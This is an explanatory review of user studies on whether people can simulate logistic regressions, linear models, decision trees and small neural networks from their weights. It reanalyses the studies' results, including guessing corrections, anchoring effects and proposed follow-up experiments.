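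Blank answers raise a similar problem. A participant who answered three of the six scenarios passed the 35% threshold and entered the analysis. Dervovic and colleagues do not explain how they handled the questions that participant left blank. If they counted blanks as incorrect, anyone who gave up halfway through a scenario would have lowered only Model B's score, because its questions came last. If they dropped the blanks, the results describe the more persistent participants.

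Counting "I don't know" as not correct is sensible when the question is whether people can predict the output, but it combines people who abstained with people who were wrong. The order of the bars in the researchers' chart shows that, among participants who gave a number, most were right for the linearised model and most were wrong for the logistic regression. The difference between the models therefore does not depend on how abstentions are counted, and this is the best evidence in the study that it reflects something real about reading the two sets of weights.

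### Who took part

The analysis included 36 people, just over a third of the colleagues the researchers invited. Volunteers for a survey about interpreting models are probably more interested in the subject than most practitioners, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the training. A wider group would therefore probably do worse, but it's unclear how much the gap between the models would change.

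It is also unclear how skilled the participants were at this task. In the first question, they ticked whether they had experience with machine learning or statistics, but the paper does not break down the answers. No question covered how often they used logistic regression. A machine learning expert who works on neural networks may not have converted log-odds to a probability for years.

Colleagues could also have wanted the linearised model to win. The group had made the method public in November 2022, and the questionnaire's introduction stated that it aimed to find out which type of model was easier to interpret. However, when asked which model they preferred, most participants said that neither was easier to reason about, which is some evidence that they weren't trying to please the researchers.

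However, the answer "neither" is ambiguous, because participants had to choose it whether they found the two models equally easy or equally hard. AIhub's account takes the responses to mean that many participants found both models challenging, and the paper infers from them that people lacked confidence in their interpretations. The question did not measure difficulty or confidence, though the study could have measured confidence by asking participants to rate it after each answer.

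### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Model B differed from Model A in two ways. It had a curve, and participants were unlikely to guess its formula. A new experiment could vary these separately.

| Condition | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| State both formulas and leave everything else unchanged | If success on the logistic regression rises sharply, the missing formula was a large part of the problem |
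| State both formulas and provide a button that converts a score to a probability | If people still fail, computing the exponential is not the main obstacle |
| Hide the formula of a straight-line model that keeps the logistic weights | If people fail here too, an unfamiliar formula is enough to defeat them without any curve |

The hidden straight line is the most informative of these. The output would be 0.5 plus the score divided by 5.2, and participants would see the weight as 0.301 instead of 0.058. It would give exactly the same outputs as Model A, with no log-odds and no curve, but the obvious guess of multiplying and adding would no longer give the right output. If practitioners did about as badly on it as on Model B, the case against logistic weights would lose most of its support from this study. If they did nearly as well as on Model A, the curve would be the more likely cause of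 their poor results on Model B.

In every condition, half of the participants should see the logistic regression first. The researchers should also choose some steps so that the regression's changes match the answer options, and include items in which the output decreases. These revisions would take very little effort and would show whether the gap on direction remains.

Slack and colleagues came closest to testing people who know the formula, using worksheets with the logistic calculation written out line by line. Their study had no linearised model for comparison, so it can show how people cope with the formula, but not how much the formula would have helped these practitioners.

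## How well do people do when every step of the calculation is written out?

Slack and colleagues wanted people who knew only arithmetic to be able to compute a logistic regression's output. They gave participants a worksheet with a blank for every intermediate result, so participants had the formula that Dervovic and colleagues withheld from practitioners.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participation. All had at least a high-school education, and each received $3.50 for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. The analysis covers the 930 who correctly answered a simple addition question and said at the end that they had made a full effort to answer correctly.

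Each participant saw three models in random order: a decision tree, drawn as a flow chart in which each test of an input leads to the next; a logistic regression; and a small neural network, which computes several weighted sums of the inputs and then uses the results as inputs to further weighted sums. For each model, the participant first worked out whether the output for a given input was "yes" or "no" (forward simulation). They then answered again after one of the input's features had changed slightly (a what-if task).

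Slack and colleagues trained the models on four synthetic datasets with two to five features. The features were meaningless and named only with letters, so participants couldn't use knowledge of credit or medicine to guess an answer. The datasets were simple enough for every type of model to classify all the test cases correctly. The researchers had planned a dataset with ten features but dropped it because the survey took too long in pilot studies. They estimated that the final version would take 20 to 30 minutes.

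### The worksheet

The logistic regression worksheet took participants through five steps:

1. Multiply each input by its weight.
2. Add the products to get the "total".
3. Add the model's constant to get the "updated total".
4. Raise 2.7 (a rounded value of e) to the power of minus the updated total, add 1, and divide 1 by the result.
5. Mark "yes" if the final answer is above 0.5, and otherwise mark "no".

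In an invented example, input a is 12 and input b is −5, their weights are 0.5 and 0.8, and the constant is −1.5. The products are 6 and −4, so the total is 2, and adding the constant gives an updated total of 0.5. Step 4 gives about 0.62, so the answer is "yes".

For the what-if question, participants saw the new inputs and their own earlier calculations, but had no new blanks to fill in. If a falls from 12 to 10 in the example, its product falls by 1 and the total becomes −0.5. Step 4 then gives about 0.38, so the answer changes to "no". A participant who noticed that only one product had changed could answer with one multiplication and one addition.

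In both cases the sign of the updated total gives the class, so a participant could skip step 4. For the what-if question, participants only had to say whether the class changed, not how far the probability moved. The study therefore tests whether people can follow a procedure, but hardly tests whether they can reason about the logistic curve, which the practitioners found hardest.

Participants could still go wrong at step 4. In the first example, someone who multiplied 2.7 by minus the updated total, instead of raising it to that power, would get 1/(1 − 1.35), or about −2.9. That is below 0.5, so they would wrongly mark "no". The same mistake leads to "no" for almost every input, because it makes the final answer negative whenever the updated total is above about 0.37. The paper's sample neural-network question ends with the same step, printed in a way that is easy to misread as multiplication.

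There is no direct evidence that participants made this mistake, but Slack and colleagues put their survey and data online, so it should be possible to check. If many people misread the step, the errors on the logistic regression should be concentrated in questions whose correct answer was "yes".

For the neural network, participants used the same kind of worksheet for each weighted sum, with one page per layer. The sample question has only two inputs, but a full calculation takes 18 multiplications, compared with two for a logistic regression with the same number of inputs. The decision tree needed no worksheet, since participants only had to compare inputs with the numbers on the chart and follow the branches.

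### Scores and guessing

The researchers balanced the questions so that guessing would not score well. For each model and dataset, they chose eight pairs of original and changed inputs. The answer was "yes" for half of the original inputs and half of the changed inputs, and it differed between the two in half of the pairs. Someone who guessed at random or always marked "no" would therefore get 50% on each task and get both right 25% of the time. Repeating the first answer on the what-if task would also do no better than guessing.

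| Model | Simulation correct | What-if correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from random guessing | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | about 233 (25%) |

A score of 64% sounds like nearly two-thirds of participants being able to run the logistic regression, but some of them must have guessed correctly. Designers of multiple-choice tests have a standard correction for this, which Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains. It assumes that a person either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. If R people are right, W are wrong and there are C options, the estimated number who knew the answer is

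R − W/(C − 1).

With two options, people who guess should be right as often as they are wrong on average, so the estimate is the number right minus the number wrong. For simulating the logistic regression, that is 592 − 338 = 254 people, or about 27% of the 930. The same calculation gives 54% for the decision tree and 20% for the neural network. On the what-if task, the figures are 25% for the logistic regression, 55% for the tree and 7% for the network.

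Frary calls the know-or-guess assumption simplistic, and warns against reading a corrected score as what people would have scored if guessing were impossible. People often know something without being sure of the answer. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) assume that most test-takers have partial knowledge and make informed guesses in their review of 21 scoring methods, *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) still use the know-or-guess model to simulate examinations, but only as a simplified baseline. They caution that its "knowledge" parameter does not directly measure competence.

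The obvious problem with applying the correction to the worksheet is that people make slips. Someone who understands every step may still multiply two negative numbers and write down a negative product. The correction treats that error as a failed guess, so it also subtracts a correct answer that someone else worked out. If people who could follow the worksheet got the wrong class through a slip 10% of the time, and everyone else guessed, a score of 64% would mean that about 34% could follow it. If they slipped 20% of the time, it would mean that about 46% could.

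People who misread step 4 as a multiplication would also look like guessers, because they would mark "no" almost every time and score about 50%, even if they had worked out the updated total correctly. Conversely, a participant who could not complete the worksheet might still mark "yes" after seeing that one product was large and positive, and the correction would count this person as knowing the answer.

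Freeman's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (1952) already listed partial knowledge, habits such as favouring one answer position, and answers that depend on one another among the factors that weaken the model behind the correction. The 27% is therefore a rough estimate. Applying the correction to both ends of the confidence interval that Slack and colleagues report for the raw score gives a range of about 18% to 38%, which accounts only for sampling error.

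### Did most people half-understand the worksheet?

The raw score of 64% could mean that everyone understood the worksheet moderately well but made frequent mistakes, or that a minority understood it and most of the others were guessing. Each person answered two questions about the logistic regression, so the published totals give some evidence about which explanation is closer to the truth.

In total, 425 people got both tasks right. About 369 would have done so if everyone had the same chance of success and success on one task were unrelated to success on the other. The following table compares all four possible results with that prediction and with a know-or-guess model, in which about 28% of people can do both tasks and the rest guess on both. The 28% was chosen so that the model reproduces the 425.

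| Result on the logistic regression | Observed | Everyone equally able | 28% know, the rest guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 425 | 369 | 425 |
| Only simulation right | 167 | 223 | 168 |
| Only what-if right | 154 | 210 | 168 |
| Both wrong | 184 | 128 | 168 |

The know-or-guess model fits much better. Its estimate of the share of people who knew the answer is also close to the simple correction's, although it uses a different part of the data. The split also shows in the what-if task, which people who got the simulation right answered correctly 72% of the time, compared with 46% for those who got it wrong, about what guessing would give.

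This doesn't prove that the rest were guessing. The what-if page showed participants their earlier calculations, so one arithmetic error could make both answers wrong and produce the same kind of link between them. Some inputs may also have been easier than others on both tasks, and someone who always marked "no" would produce the same pattern as a guesser. But the totals are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone could follow the worksheet and made occasional, unrelated slips.

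The decision tree helps show how much of this was due to logistic regression. It required no multiplication, yet 23% of participants gave the wrong class. Under the know-or-guess assumption, nearly half of the 930 could not, or did not, follow a flow chart. That is surprisingly many for people who claimed to have tried, and it suggests that many of them were inattentive or misunderstood the survey. Their failures on the logistic regression probably had the same causes. About half as many participants knew the logistic answer (27%) as knew the tree's (54%), and that ratio may be a better guide to the worksheet's difficulty than the 27% alone.

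Slack and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have understood the logistic regression and neural network tasks. Their addition question could not screen these people out because it didn't require negative numbers or powers. Other researchers have used stricter filters. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a study of how an explanation's complexity affects its users, kept only participants who could already do its task reasonably well, and acknowledged that this may have raised accuracy. Slack and colleagues' scores come from a broader online public. People who first practised with the worksheet might do considerably better.

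### Better than chance

Slack and colleagues conclude that decision trees and logistic regressions are locally interpretable and that neural networks are not, based on whether participants did better than 50% on the simulation and what-if tasks. For simulating the logistic regression, the probability of a result this far from 50% through guessing was about 2 in a million billion, after they adjusted for the 28 statistical tests they had considered. Participants also did better than chance on both tasks with the decision tree. With the neural network, they did better than chance on simulation, but their 54% on the what-if task was too close to chance to meet the standard.

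People can extract some information from a logistic regression's weights when a worksheet guides them, but doing better than guessing is a low standard for calling a model interpretable. With 930 participants, a score of about 55% would have passed the test. If each participant either knew the answer or guessed, that score could mean that only one person in ten knew it. With a larger sample, an even lower score would have passed. The test measures how confident the researchers can be that somebody in the sample did better than guessing, but a person who needs to use the model wants to know how often the answer will be right.

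Participants gave the wrong class for the logistic regression more than a third of the time. The defence attorney in Slack and colleagues' example could hardly rely on this method to check a client's risk score. Fewer than half of the participants succeeded on both tasks for the logistic regression, which is the standard the researchers set.

Their ranking of the models is better supported. The tree beat the logistic regression on both tasks by more than chance could plausibly explain, and the logistic regression beat the neural network on the what-if task. On simulation, the logistic regression led the network by only 36 people out of 930, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. They suggest this may be because the two worksheets were so similar.

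That result depends partly on how strict the adjustment was. The researchers multiplied the p-value by 28, which raised it from about 0.046 to the reported 1.3. They also used a test designed for separate groups, although the same people had answered for both models. A test for paired answers might have detected an advantage for the logistic regression, but it would be a small one given how much less arithmetic that model needs.

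People's accuracy on the two models differs more clearly in the what-if task. Among people who had simulated the neural network correctly, only 61% got its what-if question right, compared with 72% for the logistic regression. Changing one feature affects only one product in a logistic regression, but in a network it can alter every weighted sum in the first layer and everything after it. Participants had no blanks to fill in, so they had to keep track of these changes themselves.

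### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted to compare models without running a new user study each time. They proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it classifies an input, as a stand-in for the work a person would have to do. They modified the prediction code in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, to record each operation.

The count is the same for every input to a given trained logistic regression or neural network, but it varies for a decision tree because some inputs reach an answer after fewer comparisons.

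Before collecting the data, the researchers registered predictions that people would take longer and be less accurate as the number of operations rose. Time rose as predicted on all three measures (simulation, the what-if task and the two combined), most clearly on simulation. Simulating the neural network took noticeably longer than simulating the other models. In some cases it took more than 30 minutes, longer than the researchers had expected most people to need for the whole survey. They conclude that people could not simulate neural networks in practice when time was short, even though participants' results on the network had passed their test against chance. They also suspect that participants kept going for fear of losing their payment.

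Participants spent much less time on the what-if task than on simulation for all three models. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reasoning about the change instead of running the whole model again. That is plausible for the logistic regression, since those who had simulated it correctly usually got the what-if answer right too. But the shorter time alone is weak evidence, because even mechanical recalculation took fewer steps with the earlier results on the page, and guessing takes almost no time.

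The evidence for the prediction about accuracy was much weaker. The paper's abstract states that accuracy falls as the number of operations rises, but this pattern was clear only for decision trees. The researchers found no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. They suggest that a trend may have been hard to see because the operation counts for each of these models covered a fairly narrow range, or that accuracy on these models may depend less on the number of operations.

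The split between people who knew the procedure and people who guessed would help explain this. Extra lines on a worksheet give someone who understands the procedure more chances to make a mistake, but they don't affect the accuracy of someone who is guessing. If most participants were guessing, average accuracy would barely change as the number of lines rose. The extra lines would mainly add to the time taken by those who were doing the calculation.

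A count of computer operations is also a crude measure of human effort. Multiplying −85 by −2.42 counts about the same as comparing two whole numbers, though a person is likely to want a calculator only for the multiplication. For the logistic regression, the count also includes step 4, which a participant could skip.

Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations, because participants consistently failed to do both tasks for the largest networks. But every model of that size in the study was a neural network, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or the type of model.

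## How much do more weights and harder formulas reduce accuracy?

Changing only the number of weights in a linear model separates the effect of its size from that of its type. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using regressions that predict the selling prices of apartments. They recruited 3,800 people for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

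Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite two studies of models made of rules. Lage and colleagues (2019) found that people's ability to simulate a decision set (a collection of if-then rules) depended on its size and the number of cognitive chunks in it. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) studied how decision tables and decision trees affect people's accuracy and confidence. Simulating a weighted sum is a different task because every term requires arithmetic.

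### Two weights or eight

Participants saw eight features of each apartment on New York's Upper West Side: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that used all eight features or only bathrooms and square footage. They also randomly showed each participant either the model's weights or a closed box with arrows leading into it from the features it used. These two assignments produced four groups, and a fifth group had no model.

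The 1,250 participants in the first experiment came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Those who saw the weights also read a plain-English description of the model, which the bank's practitioners did not get. Everyone who was shown a model then practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the real selling price of each. In the test, they guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

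*Simulation error* is the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of it. If the model predicts $1.2 million, guesses of $1.0 million and $1.4 million each have an error of $200,000. The researchers compared groups on the first ten test apartments, which had ordinary layouts.

The two-feature model was easy to calculate because the researchers had rounded its weights. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) give the weights as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the published predictions imply a constant of −$260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the prediction is $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million.

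The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added six more weights. On the ten test apartments, the six extra terms together changed the prediction by about $32,000 on average, and never by more than about $75,000. The researchers had chosen ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so someone who ignored all six extra weights would have given the right rounded answer every time. Participants could not have known this from the weights alone, though the practice apartments gave them a hint.

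### Showing eight weights made people worse

Simulation errors were smallest among people who saw two weights and largest among those who saw eight. The gap was $129,000, about 11% of the average selling price. In the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American prices and found the same pattern among 750 new participants.

The other gaps in the following table are calculated backwards from the published test statistics. Three of these statistics (for showing the weights, the number of features, and the two combined) determine the relative positions of the four group averages, and the $129,000 sets the scale. The results closely match the direct comparisons that the researchers report.

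| Model as presented | Extra error over the best group, experiment 1 | Share of the largest gap, experiment 1 | Share of the largest gap, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| Two features, weights hidden | about $74,000 | 57% | 61% |
| Eight features, weights hidden | about $107,000 | 83% | 75% |
| Eight features, weights shown | $129,000 | 100% | 100% |

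Seeing the weights helped a great deal when the model had two features, but not when it had eight. With eight features, people who saw the weights were off by about $22,000 more than people who saw only a black box. The evidence for this difference is modest in the first experiment (p is about 0.04) and stronger in the second (about 0.007). The researchers' own test can't show whether this difference is real, because it compares the eight-weight group with the other three groups combined, and one of those had the easy two-weight model.

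People could simulate a hidden model because they saw ten of its predictions during practice and another after each guess in the test, which is enough to learn roughly what the model predicts for a large or small apartment. The eight-weight group saw the same examples, so seeing the weights must have led some of them to use a less accurate method. Perhaps they started the sum and left out terms that mattered, or were confused by the negative weight on total rooms, which the researchers suspect looked like a mistake.

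### Did visible weights change how people used the advice?

On the ordinary apartments, participants who had a model priced more accurately than those without one, but less accurately than the model alone, so they would have done better to follow it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people who saw two weights to stay closer to the model's predictions than people with a hidden eight-feature model. They found no detectable difference in either experiment (p = 0.5 and p = 0.63).

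In the first experiment, the two-weight group expressed more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment. The accuracy of people's own estimates also varied little. In the first experiment, the largest gap between any two groups with a model was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

A third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they met the model, and then revised each estimate after seeing its prediction. The researchers calculated the *weight of advice*,

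|final estimate − initial estimate| / |model's prediction − initial estimate|.

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the model's prediction, with 1 meaning they adopt it. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice ranged from 0.55 to 0.64, and the planned comparison between a model with two visible weights and one with eight hidden weights again found no clear difference (p = 0.2). Labelling the hidden model "Human Expert" also made no detectable difference.

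The paper's appendix reports two comparisons with opposite results. In one, the two groups who saw the model's weights relied more on its advice than the two groups who did not (p = 0.001). In a similar comparison from the first experiment, people who saw the weights deviated more from the model's predictions (p = 0.016). Neither comparison was among the registered hypotheses, and together they give little reason to think that visible weights reliably make people follow a model more or less.

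### Three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment

The last two test apartments had too many bathrooms for their size. Apartment 11 had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and predicted a price of about $1.5 million.

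People who saw the weights were worse at spotting such errors, though the researchers had expected them to be better. On apartment 12, they stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a hidden model did (p = 0.003), and the two-weight group put the price at $1.48 million on average. The second experiment gave the same result (p < 0.001).

Showing people the weights has a well-supported but small effect. The published sums of squares imply that it brought people's estimates about $37,000 closer to the model's price of $1.5 million, or 2.5% of the price. In the second experiment, the improvement was about $7,000 on a price of $150,000.

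In the first experiment, showing the weights made no detectable difference to how far people moved from the model's price for apartment 11, but it made their own estimates less accurate (p < 0.001). People without a model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

In the third experiment, however, people who saw weights were no worse than the others at correcting either price. One reason Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest is information overload, meaning that a crowded display draws attention away from the apartment's odd layout, not that it strains working memory. In this experiment, people had already studied every apartment before the model appeared.

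They also suspect *anchoring*, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the earlier experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who saw a model with two weights had simulated its inflated price well, so the number on their screen was high. People who couldn't see the model's weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own initial estimate instead.

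### Was it overload?

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and dropped the guessing step, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of the participants saw a red message beside each odd apartment, pointing out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The odd apartments were apartment 12 from earlier and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet and a predicted price of $1.14 million.

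Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to both inflated prices than people who did not (p < 0.001 for each). With the message, participants in general moved further from the model, and the difference between those who saw the weights and those who did not was no longer significant. The researchers conclude that the message helped people notice what they had missed because of overload.

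The evidence that the message removed the effect is good for only one of the apartments. A difference can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is about the same size in both. A rough comparison of the published statistics suggests that the message shrank the effect for the 726-square-foot apartment (p ≈ 0.01), but the change for the smaller one could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.19).

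Overload also seems an unlikely explanation for the display with only two weights, since people simulated the model best with that display. The weights may instead have persuaded people. In a small trial run for the third experiment, people who saw two weights began to give initial estimates closer to the model's, before they had seen its prediction for that apartment. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the weights from earlier apartments. Someone who accepts that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may not find $1.5 million absurd for an apartment with three bathrooms.

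A message that the layout is unusual would both weaken this belief and draw attention to the layout, so the fourth experiment's results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no direct evidence of how participants were thinking. Regardless of the explanation, they suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until they ask to see them.

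### A formula for the difficulty of formulas

All of these models were plain weighted sums, so the experiments cannot show how much a harder operation would reduce accuracy. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues tried to estimate this for mathematical formulas in general in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). They wanted a score a computer could use while searching for formulas that people can read.

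The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas from variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Their online survey received 334 responses to eight questions with four options each, for a total of 2,672 answers. They advertised the survey to university departments, on a Reddit forum about mathematics and on Twitter, so respondents were probably more comfortable with formulas than most people.

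Four of the eight questions tested simulatability. In one example, the formula is (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is about −41. The other answer choices are −410, 410 and −20.5. The other four questions tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether its output stays within bounds.

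Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Virgolin and colleagues rescaled confidence to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied the average by the share of correct answers. For example, if 80% of answers about a kind of formula were right and average confidence was two-thirds, the score would be about 53%. The score is lower than accuracy when people are not fully confident, and it combines answers to both types of question.

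After grouping similar formulas, they had 73 data points, to which they fitted the equation

score = 79.1 − 0.2L − 0.5N − 3.4F − 4.5C.

L is the formula's length, counting every variable, constant and operation. N is the number of operations, and F is the number of those operations that go beyond basic arithmetic, such as cosine. C is the number of times one of these harder operations acts directly on the result of another. The equation explained about half of the variation in scores, with an average error of 26%.

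The same equation can give a rough score for an ordinary linear or logistic regression. A weighted sum of k features has k variables, k + 1 constants, k multiplications and k additions, so its length is 4k + 1 and it has 2k operations. Each extra feature therefore lowers the score by 1.8 points, 0.8 for the added length and 1.0 for the added operations.

The logistic function adds two constants, an addition, a division and an exponential. Together, these lower the score by 5.9 points, of which 1.0 is for length, 1.5 for operations and 3.4 for the exponential. (The minus sign in e^(−z) does not lower the score if one reverses the signs of the weights and the constant.)

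| Formula | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Two features, linear | 75.3 |
| Two features, logistic | 69.4 |
| Eight features, linear | 64.5 |
| Eight features, logistic | 58.6 |

By this estimate, adding a logistic function reduces accuracy about as much as adding three features, and going from two features to eight reduces it nearly twice as much as the logistic function does. These figures are extrapolations. They treat an exponential as about as hard as a square root or a cosine, because the survey contained no exponentials. The eight-feature sum has 33 symbols, more than the survey's limit on nesting allowed. The survey's constants were small whole numbers or multiples of 3.14, and the equation would give the same score to a model with weights of 0.301 and 0.614 as to one with those simpler constants.

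Even so, Dervovic and colleagues' practitioners did 23 to 50 percentage points worse at judging the size of a change when the model had a logistic curve, far more than the 6 points that Virgolin and colleagues' equation suggests. The two numbers measure different things, and rough arithmetic is enough to choose between options as far apart as −41 and 410, but not between 0.10 and 0.20. However, Virgolin and colleagues' respondents could see the whole formula and the practitioners could not, so the comparison makes it somewhat more likely that the missing formula caused much of the practitioners' trouble.

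### Counting what is on the page

Counts of the operations a computer or person performs ignore how a model looks. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) instead counts the pieces of a chart that a reader has to take in. It compares two common ways of presenting a model. A *sparse linear model* keeps only the most important features and shows a bar for each. A *generalised additive model*, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve, which fits the data better but takes more reading.

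They treat each stretch of a curve between turning points as one *visual chunk*, so a curve with three peaks and troughs has four chunks. The total cognitive load is proportional to

(chunks in curves) + α × (straight-line graphs) + β × (bars).

The constants α and β adjust for how much easier or harder straight lines and bars are to read than a piece of curve. Abdul and colleagues estimated them from the time people took to read and memorise charts. A model shown as a four-chunk curve, a two-chunk curve and three bars would have a load of 6 + 3β.

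Their method, COGAM, starts from a GAM and smooths its curves, replaces some with bars, and drops features that matter little. After simulations on four datasets, they tested COGAM charts, sparse linear models and full GAMs with 398 people. They report that COGAM can lower cognitive load without losing accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding to the load. Accuracy here refers to the explanation, not to how well its readers predict. According to NUS Computing's own account, *Human-centred explainable AI*, the study also measured how well people remembered the charts and could apply them to new cases.

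Abdul and colleagues argue that one curve can be more meaningful and easier to remember than several weights. If they are right, cutting features is only one way to make a model easier to read, and a single well-chosen graph may be easier to follow than a short list of weights. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) considers how the number of peaks and troughs in a curve affects how mentally demanding readers find it.

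This count measures the effort of reading a chart but leaves out the arithmetic. A bar adds β to the load whether its weight is 1,000 or 0.301. The load also has no term for the function in the general GAM formula that links the sum to the outcome, which in a logistic model is the S-shaped curve. A linear and a logistic regression with the same bars would therefore have the same cognitive load, although only the logistic one requires the reader to compute an exponential.

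### Terms, operations or display?

For the apartment models, much of the loss of accuracy seems to have come from showing people six more numbers when they could not tell which ones they could ignore. The longer calculation does not fully explain the loss, because the eight-weight group could have used the two-weight group's arithmetic and been right to the nearest $100,000, and people who saw no weights at all made smaller errors. The type of operation cannot explain it either, because every model only multiplied and added.

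Each extra weight in these experiments also added a number to the screen, so the effect of more terms still can't be separated from the effect of a more crowded display. A researcher could separate them by showing all eight weights and marking the two that affect the prediction most. If simulation errors fell to nearly the level of the two-weight group, the crowded display would be the main cause. Giving participants a calculator that adds up all eight products would show how much of the remaining error comes from arithmetic.

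A few extra weights may reduce accuracy only slightly. Slack and colleagues saw no clear drop in accuracy across logistic regressions with two to five features, although guessing may have hidden a drop.

The practitioners' difficulty has a different cause. They did much worse on one of their two models because it used a logistic function and nobody had told them so. The number of terms and the display can't explain the gap, since both models had two weights and a constant in the same layout.

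## How do people combine weights when they predict a model's answer?

Accuracy scores measure how often people predict a model's answer correctly, but not how they use its weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted the answers of a small neural network. The network used six attributes to classify either wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. The researchers renamed the two answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

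The researchers fitted simpler models, called *surrogates*, to the network's answers and showed the students these instead of the network's own parameters. One surrogate was a decision tree, and the other was a logistic regression, which students saw as a table of attribute values, weights and a constant. A positive total meant Type 2 and a negative total meant Type 1, so students didn't need the logistic function.

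### Calculating, or judging by the bars

Some students multiplied and added only roughly, rounding the products and ignoring attributes that seemed to contribute little. Rawshan and colleagues call this *approximate calculation*. It worked badly when the total was close to zero. One student said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me".

Other students combined the sign of each weight with the length of a bar beside the value, instead of multiplying. The bar showed whether the value was low or high for that attribute. For example, if alcohol was high and its weight was positive, they counted that towards Type 2. The researchers call this *feature attribution*. Students who used it paid most attention to the attributes they thought most influential, and some revised those beliefs after seeing the network's answers.

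The two strategies can give different answers. The following example uses invented weights, the ranges from the researchers' tutorial, and a constant of −20.5.

| Attribute | Range | Weight | Value for this wine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (%) | 9.3 to 12.0 | +2 | 11.7 (high) | +23.4 |
| Vinegar taint (g/L) | 0.31 to 0.745 | −4 | 0.70 (high) | −2.8 |
| Sulphates (g/L) | 0.5 to 0.85 | +2 | 0.55 (low) | +1.1 |

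The total is 1.2, so the answer is Type 2. But a student who relies on the bars sees one attribute pointing to Type 2 (high alcohol) and two pointing to Type 1 (high vinegar taint and low sulphates), and may well choose Type 1. Comparing the weights' sizes doesn't help, because vinegar taint has the largest weight but varies so little that alcohol can change the total three times as much.

If the alcohol falls to 11.0, the total becomes −0.2 and the answer is Type 1. The student who judges by the bars is right, but a student who calculates with only the two largest numbers gets 22 − 20.5 = 1.5 and wrongly chooses Type 2.

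It is unclear how many people would have thought of judging by the bars on their own, because the tutorial presented this as a "possible shortcut". Its advice was to focus on attributes that usually have large products and to notice when their bars were very high or low.

People don't necessarily add up every contribution, even when the multiplication is done for them. In *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while using various explanations. One of these showed each attribute's contribution to the prediction as a bar pointing towards one answer or the other. Students using these bars often looked only at the largest, and considered the smaller ones when the answer seemed close. One student just counted the bars on each side.

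### Accuracy with weights and with a tree

The main experiment in *Rules or Weights?* had 340 online participants, not counting another 300 who were excluded for failing a comprehension check. Each participant made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to change the network's answer by altering one attribute. (The paper reports 27,600 trials, but 340 people with 80 trials each would make 27,200.) Some participants saw weights, some a tree, and some a mixture. On some trials the explanation was hidden, so they had to work from memory. They saw the network's answer after every prediction.

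Half of the correct answers were Type 1, so guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Explanation | Correct when visible | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Tree | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms | Weights | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Wine | Tree | 74.8% | 63.9% |
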